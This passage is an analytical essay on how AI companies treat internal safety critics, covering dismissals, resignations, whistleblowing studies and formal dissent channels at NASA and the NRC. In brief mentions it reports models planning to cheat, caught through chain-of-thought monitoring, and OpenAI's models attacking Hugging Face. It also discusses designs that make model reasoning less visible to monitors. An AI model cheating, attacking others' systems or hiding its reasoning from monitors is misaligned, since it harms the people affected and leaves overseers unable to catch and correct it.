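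More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at the company. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google then finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure and changed some of its procedures, but did not publish the findings. The paper passed peer review and appeared at a conference in March.

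### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on superalignment, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear at the time what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner gave his account on a podcast that June.

He said he had written a memo about the company's poor protection against foreign spies and had shared it with board members after a serious security incident. The company gave him a formal warning. He had also declined to sign the letter demanding that the board resign after it dismissed Altman. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues shared documents this way all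 the time. By his account, the company told him the security memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI later said it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *OpenAI #8* that the public had heard only Aschenbrenner's account.

Both sides could be partly right. Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document, but an employer may have a real rule against that and enforce it only against people it finds troublesome. Nobody has published what OpenAI did to other employees who sent similar documents to outsiders, which one would need to know to settle the question.

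Other employees had also complained about security to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. This suggests that Aschenbrenner's memo addressed an important subject, but it is not evidence about why he lost his job.

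### Wang, Korbak and Balesni

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates OpenAI's most disputed dismissals to 1 October 2026. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni all worked on safety and had spoken openly about it. Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but happy that it let him say so. Wang had signed the July letter that asked for a way to slow AI development.

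The three were particularly worried about losing a way to monitor what models are doing. Many models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer, and people who read it can sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, with Wang among its co-authors, that urged companies to preserve this way of monitoring models. By the summer of 2026, researchers were discussing designs that would reason for longer and write down less. Balesni and others drafted a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

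On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source and suspected that the three researchers had given details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the inquiry. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to write to Greenblatt on the app Signal. A week later the company called them into separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

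After firing three AI safety researchers, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it also said it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had mentioned. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ reported. It has not said what information they mishandled.

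All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Each of them also describes a different explanation from OpenAI:

- Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it.
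- Balesni says the company told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. He had shared his proposal with Greenblatt after removing company secrets, and says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.
- Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and says she reported the one sensitive message that she opened by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that the access itself was not a problem.

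Balesni calls the dismissals pretextual, meaning that the stated reasons hide the real one. He believes the company dismissed people as punishment for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak thinks the company dismissed him because he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor models.

On 8 October the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. It asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. They also wanted written rules on such contacts, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that former colleagues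 had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, though Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Nobody has shown that any of the three researchers leaked a secret, or that an executive wanted to punish them for their views. The use of disappearing messages is weak evidence for either side, because many people in Silicon Valley use them as a routine precaution, and they erase the record that could have cleared the researchers.

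A leak inquiry ended with the dismissal of three outspoken safety researchers. This is less suspicious than it looks, because investigators were looking for people who talked to an outside safety researcher, and such people tend to be outspoken about safety. Suppose 20 employees were in regular contact with groups like Redwood and 15 of them were known critics. If investigators picked three of the 20 at random, all three would be critics about 40% of the time.

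OpenAI's silence counts against it more. The company says it keeps employment matters private, and there can be good legal reasons for that. Privacy would explain why it has told the public so little. But the three say it never gave them a written explanation of what they had done, and privacy would not explain that. It might be trying to avoid creating evidence for a lawsuit. A company with a clear case could show its evidence in confidence to an independent investigator whom both sides accepted.

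Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. Constantin reports that they asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups. They wanted answers by 13 November. Neither a reply nor a lawsuit by the researchers appears to have been publicly reported. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

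On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine parts of its safety work. In September Altman had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give such evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall well short of that promise. They are short pilots, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three former employees also see the agreements as a retreat. They may be right even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them.

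### Conceding part of the point

OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements in 2024 is the clearest case of an AI company giving way to a former employee. Concessions are usually smaller. In autumn 2026 critics attacked Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal bill that would limit who could stop a dangerous AI project. As Wiblin describes the bill in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order to halt a model's training, and would have to convince a court in Washington that the danger was imminent. The order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also override many state laws.

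After the criticism, Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and attributed the trouble to communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency shut-off switches. It did not offer to let states halt training themselves, which was Wiblin's main demand.

Much of the criticism came from outsiders, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's own staff contributed. Wiblin thinks companies listen partly because they fear their employees will decide they work for the bad guys. That is plausible because researchers are hard to replace. But a company can satisfy many of them by changing a few clauses and apologising for its tone, so a critic should check whether the new text would change any of the company's decisions.

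### Feasibility critics and safety critics

When someone says that a project cannot work, organisations usually reply that it is still research. Commander Offutt gave Parnas this reply, and it would have been odd for the Pentagon to say it agreed with him and then continue the project. Meta kept Yann LeCun as chief scientist while it backed the language models he doubted. Managers can wait out a critic who thinks a project cannot work, because they expect the next result to prove her wrong.

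Companies more often tell safety critics that they share the concern. Altman said Leike was right, and OpenAI strongly agreed with a letter from three researchers it had just dismissed. No frontier AI company wants to argue publicly that safety is unimportant, so the dispute tends to move from the danger to the critic's behaviour, such as whether she followed the review procedure, sent an angry email or talked to the wrong person. Gebru, Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and the three dismissed researchers all ended up defending their conduct.

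This difference doesn't always hold. Nira Schwartz began by objecting that the project wasn't feasible, and said TRW dismissed her for persisting, while Evan Hubinger said that AI could kill everyone and kept his job. In these cases, the secrets a critic could reveal seem to have mattered more than how alarming the opinion was. An objection to a particular model design may reveal a secret, which a general warning about extinction does not. But these are only a handful of famous cases.

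The two kinds of critic also face different burdens of proof. A manager usually has to make some case that a project will work before anyone pays for it, but a safety critic may have to prove that the project is dangerous. In January 2003 engineers at NASA, the US space agency, asked for pictures of the shuttle Columbia because foam had struck its wing during launch. Managers refused, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The investigating board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone had to prove it was safe.

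### Formal channels for dissent

NASA rewrote its rules after Columbia. A member of a project team can now accept a decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, she and the manager set out the facts and both positions, and the next level of management decides. If she still disagrees, she can appeal, as far as the head of the agency. Engineering and safety officers also have their own line of authority, separate from the project's managers, so the person they contradict doesn't control their budget.

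The system had an early test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. The episode shows that two senior officials could oppose a launch on the record and keep their jobs, and that Griffin had to answer their reasons before the flight. A junior engineer might find this much harder. NASA also has no comparison that shows how many accidents the rules have prevented.

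The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of nuclear power plants, has had a similar procedure since the 1970s or early 1980s. An employee who thinks the agency has made a mistake on a technical question, and cannot settle it with her supervisor, can file a written "differing professional opinion". A small panel of people who did not make the original decision examines it, and the employee can suggest one member. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes a decision that the employee can appeal.

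Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, spent about a decade warning about cracked tubes in steam generators, which carry heat from the reactor. In 2001 a group from the agency's independent advisory committee agreed that several of his points needed more research, but it did not call for an end to the practice he opposed. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could survive stronger earthquakes. The agency rejected his opinion and his appeal, and he went on working for the agency.

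These cases show that the NRC's procedure can produce a reasoned answer, and sometimes new research, though it can be very slow. They don't show that employees can use it safely. A 2018 study by the agency's own staff reported that some employees who had raised differing views believed they had suffered for it, for instance in their appraisals. People who lose an argument may mistake an ordinary bad appraisal for retaliation, but a colleague who hears their story may still decide to keep quiet.

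AI companies have less of a track record in handling internal critics. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked OpenAI to describe its policies against retaliation and say who oversaw its reporting channels. OpenAI now has a published policy on raising concerns and an anonymous hotline. In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it, or to the board if the report was about that officer.

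Neither company seems to have published how many reports it receives, how many it upholds, how long it takes to answer or what happens to the careers of people who identify themselves. Without this information, outsiders can't tell a channel that works from one that nobody trusts. Most of these channels also lack the main feature of the NRC's procedure, a panel that has to answer a technical argument in writing, and they are better suited to reporting a broken rule than to arguing that a rule is too weak.

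A better internal channel might not have helped Balesni, who had already taken his proposal to a board member. His dispute with the company was about talking to outsiders, and Anthropic has offered a clearer rule on that. In October 2026 it told staff that they should share information with METR's embedded evaluators, except in certain categories. One of these is model architectures, the designs that Balesni and Korbak were worried about. An Anthropic researcher with the same worry would know what she could share with METR, but that wouldn't include the design that worried her.

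OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research also limits what employees can achieve. Apollo may not publish anything it learns from talking to them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but an employee who tells Apollo about a problem depends on OpenAI to confirm it unless Apollo can check records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can still say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

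## Does leaving or speaking out change anything?

In a survey of federal employees cited by Near and Miceli, far more people cared whether a report would do some good than whether they would be safe from retaliation. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that an AI researcher will change anything by leaving or speaking out, because failed warnings leave few records. But researchers have counted whistleblowers and protest resignations in other fields, and several AI companies have now had public resignations whose consequences can be traced.

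### Counting whistleblowers and protesters

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* is a recent study of how whistleblowing goes. Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of RAND wrote it to help governments design an office that would take tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from Wikipedia's list of whistleblowers and a list by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports, and they reported results as ranges where the sources left some cases unclear.

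The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his mid-forties with a good position in an organisation of more than 10,000 people. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. Fraud and safety violations were the most common subjects. At least 77% of the insiders spoke up while they still had the job, so the study provides little evidence about people who resign first.

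At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Whistleblowers have an obvious motive to present themselves this way, so Beri and Baker compared their accounts with other people's. About a quarter also had some financial motive, and at least a third seemed to hold a grudge, though a grudge evidently doesn't stop a report from being true or useful.

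Between 57% and 67% of the sample suffered retaliation, and four people received death threats. The retaliation rate is roughly three times the 21% in the Ethics Resource Center's survey of ordinary workplaces, which isn't surprising in a sample of notable cases. Speaking out harmed the careers of about half the sample and helped the careers of between 17% and 30%.

The wrongdoing was usually ongoing rather than a single event. In the 19 ongoing cases with a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. In at least 53% of all cases, the organisation later faced another whistleblower. Most of these organisations were very large, so a later report does not necessarily mean the old problem had returned.

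The study can't show how often whistleblowing works, because Beri and Baker included only reports that had succeeded. Lists of famous cases also tend to overrepresent successes. Suppose 1,000 insiders report wrongdoing and 100 of them get it stopped. If half of the successes become famous but only 2% of the failures do, a list of famous cases will contain 50 successes and 18 failures. Judging from that list, whistleblowing would appear to work about 74% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

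Beri and Baker mention that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. That is fewer than one person for every 500 tips, but the ratio doesn't measure how often tips succeed, since many are worthless and awards can come years later.

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales avoided part of this problem in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by starting from frauds instead of whistleblowers. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors about 10% and the SEC about 7%. In health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of cases with a named employee, that person said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or changed their duties.

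Employees therefore expose a good deal of fraud, but most of the fraud that is discovered is found in other ways. The same economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are ever discovered.

A researcher who resigns over a company's direction usually has no fraud to report, so she is more like a government official who resigns over policy than a whistleblower. *Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, counted 389 resignations from senior posts in the US government between 1900 and 1970. The official protested in public in only 34 of them, just under 9%. British ministers did so much more often, because they kept their seats in Parliament and could attack the policy from there. American officials lost their platform when they left their jobs, and the few who protested rarely returned to high office.

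Weisband and Franck measured how rare public protest was, which doesn't show what it achieves. Unlike a British minister, an AI researcher who resigns has no seat in Parliament from which to speak, but she can now reach millions of people in a day if enough people share what she writes.

### Adler, Sharma and Hitzig

Steven Adler, who had led safety work on OpenAI's product launches, announced in January 2025 that he had left after four years. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the race to artificial general intelligence "a very risky gamble" and said that no company had a solution to alignment. He hoped the companies would be candid about the regulation needed to stop them all from speeding up.

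On the day of Adler's announcement, investors were alarmed by a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sam Altman responded to DeepSeek by saying OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Adler's warning that competition would make everyone hurry was a good forecast, but it had little chance of slowing anyone down that week.

Adler had a better opportunity in April, when he and eleven other former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, opposing a plan that would have ended the nonprofit parent's control of the company. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. The brief may have helped a little, but Musk and many charities had also objected, and the attorneys general had legal powers over the nonprofit that the former employees lacked. That September, California passed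 SB 53, which requires some of the openness Adler wanted, though its sponsor was already working on such laws before Adler's announcement.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. The letter drew a lot of attention but made no specific demand, so colleagues who agreed with it had no proposal to support. Anthropic still weakened its safety commitments later that month.

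Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week and explained why in the New York Times. The company had just begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig feared that a company with a record of people's illnesses, marriages and religious doubts would be tempted to use it to manipulate those people, though she didn't object to advertising itself. She proposed alternatives, such as a surcharge on businesses to pay for everyone else's free access, or an independent board with binding power over how the company uses conversations.

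Her request was much more precise than Adler's or Sharma's, but OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. It had hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing, and it had already made the decision she wanted to change. She might have had more influence a year earlier, when the company was still choosing how to earn money from those users, though she may well have tried then.

### What followed Coxon's resignation

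Jacob Coxon's announcement in September 2026 reached far more people. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a pseudonymous blog, reports that it got 169 million views in five days, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. The blogger attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues confirming what he said instead of keeping quiet. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thinks the message was old and that people had finally become frightened enough to believe it. Both explanations are plausible. Coxon had also prepared by revising the posts with a friend and asking about ten people to share them, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*.

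The former Anthropic researcher appealed to other researchers and suggested that safety might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that the researcher hadn't said what people should do. That criticism is a little harsh, though the researcher raised the ban only as a possibility.

Within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause on advanced AI and a new committee. But the House's Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House had four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that such extreme predictions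 usually undermine the credibility of whoever makes them. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published an essay that called for slower development of the most powerful models. Altman, Musk and the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind supported him. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But as paddo points out, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had raised the idea of a ban.

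The agreement seems to have had some effect, although the blogger concludes that it "changed nothing". Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators access, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, though on weaker terms than it had promised. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing more capable models, and Zvi Mowshowitz was writing about new ones from each by the week of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

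It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and KJZZ reports that the attack contributed to his decision to leave. The attack also alarmed the people who later responded to him, so his resignation and their response partly share a cause. The July petition had already asked for a way to slow development, and OpenAI's chief scientist had warned the day before Coxon's post that the world was unprepared, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*. An essay with so many prominent supporters may have taken more than four days to arrange. Coxon probably hastened statements that were already likely and drew far more attention to them.

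Former employees have also testified to lawmakers. Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that companies could automate AI research "any year now" (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). On 5 October Coxon testified to New York's city council, which was considering a kill switch, independent checks on AI systems and rewards for whistleblowers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*).

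At a New York City Council hearing, the speaker asked the companies to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that she didn't know, but that even 1% would not be "remotely acceptable". The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* also quotes her as saying that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that they can keep those models under human control. Her statement is not binding, but critics inside and outside OpenAI can ask to see that case before the next training run.

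### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff got much more from their employer in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. After the press reported the contract that March, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel it and promise that Google would never build technology for war. The number of signatures later passed 4,000, about 5% of the workforce, and around a dozen people resigned.

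In early June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later, Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The principles still allowed other military work, so the signatories got the cancellation they had asked for but only part of the promise.

The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first and was due to end, so Google could meet the petition's demand without breaking an agreement or losing much money. Google also needed AI specialists, who were scarce and could easily find other jobs. A petition asking Google to abandon its search engine would almost certainly have failed, even with twice as many signatures.

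Google kept the promise for less than seven years. In February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. By then the company had also become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's military work.

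The protest achieved a good deal for engineers who wanted no part in drone warfare, since Google gave up the work for several years. It is much harder to see that it slowed the military use of AI, because the Pentagon carried on with Maven using other contractors, notably Palantir.

### More pressure or fewer critics?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, thinks AI companies respond to pressure. He calls the record of such pressure "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" involved. He says companies respond because they fear losing staff and because many people inside them want to do the right thing. He also thinks governments will often be too slow, so the only quick check on a company may be outrage from its employees and the public. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes quit, journalists to dig out information, and experts to explain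 what is wrong.

Leaving or speaking out has sometimes changed what a company does. OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements after public criticism, and Google chose not to renew its Project Maven contract after employees protested. But people remember successes better than the memos that nobody answered, so protest probably works less often than these cases suggest.

In November 2023, OpenAI staff threatened a mass departure, which helped bring Altman back as chief executive within five days. It was the most effective protest by an AI company's staff, and it opposed the directors who had tried to restrain him. Leike and Kokotajlo apparently didn't sign the staff's letter, according to Transformer. Staff can change a company's decisions when most of them want the same thing, but the people most worried about safety are usually a minority.

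Resignations can make that minority smaller. In May 2024, Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two whom OpenAI had dismissed. Of the ten people who had contributed to the substance of a safety-grants announcement the previous December, only three were still at the company. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half the staff who had once worked on long-term risks had left.

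Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about safety. If 50 of them resign and 10% of their replacements share the worry, the number falls to 55. The next petition will attract just over half as many signatures, although nobody has changed their mind. Managers could easily conclude that the concern has faded.

The loss is larger when the people who leave were doing work few others could do. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who says the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been central to the July petition, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and the attempt to agree on common standards for monitoring models. The effect inside the company is much the same whether such people resign or are dismissed.

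A company may respond to a public resignation with reassurance but no new resources to replace what it has lost. OpenAI had just closed Leike's team when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded to his resignation. They wrote that they didn't mind if safety delayed a release, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

People who leave can do things that employees can't. Kokotajlo could hardly have exposed the exit agreements while keeping his job, and he now runs a small research group that informs legislators. Others have joined METR, where they can examine several companies instead of one. A departure does the most harm when someone who had been winning arguments inside the company leaves the field and says little.

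In November, Coxon told an audience at Stanford University, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving." According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he still wasn't convinced that he was having more impact than if he had stayed to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back. He had done only a week of safety research, so the company lost little safety work when he left. His doubt applies more strongly to someone who had been doing that research for years.

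### Evidence, numbers, timing and the right recipient

A few cases can suggest which features make a protest succeed, but they can't prove it, particularly since the successful ones tend to have several of these features at once.

Specific evidence makes a warning hard to dismiss. OpenAI's leaders could have disputed claims that the company intimidated critics, but they couldn't dispute an exit agreement that Vox had read. Erika Cheung's letter about Theranos gave inspectors something to check in the laboratory. Coxon published no documents, and his central claim was about what his colleagues believed. Readers had reason to believe it because colleagues such as Evan Hubinger could confirm it under their own names. Without their confirmation, readers would have had little besides a former employee's impression. According to Kleine Zeitung, the head of Hugging Face compared asking Coxon, a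 pretraining researcher, about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change.

Having more signatories helps a petition but doesn't guarantee its success. Jasmine Wang guessed that the signatories of the July 2026 petition made up 8% to 10% of all employees of frontier AI companies, which would be a larger share than signed the Maven letter. But the Maven signatories asked their employer to drop one contract, while the 2026 signatories asked the American government to support a way of pacing the whole industry, which a company can't grant even if it wants to keep every employee who signed.

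Timing is partly luck. Adler had to compete with DeepSeek for attention, and Coxon posted when the Hugging Face attack was still in the news. But a researcher can often find out when a contract comes up for renewal or when the board will decide on a release. An objection is much easier for the company to accept before that date than after it. Hitzig's case suggests that resigning on the day a policy begins may bring the most publicity but have little chance of changing the policy.

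It also matters whether the person who hears the warning can act on it. Pichai could drop a contract, the attorneys general could object to OpenAI's restructuring, and a federal regulator could inspect Theranos. New York's city council may be able to set conditions for AI systems that companies use in the city, but it has no obvious way to stop a training run in California. Coxon told the council that a kill switch might help in the short term but that the country needed a slowdown.

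By the time Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he had concluded that only political action would slow the companies, as he told AFP in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). A federal law could make all the main American companies slow down, but Congress had not passed one, and President Trump had dismissed the danger.
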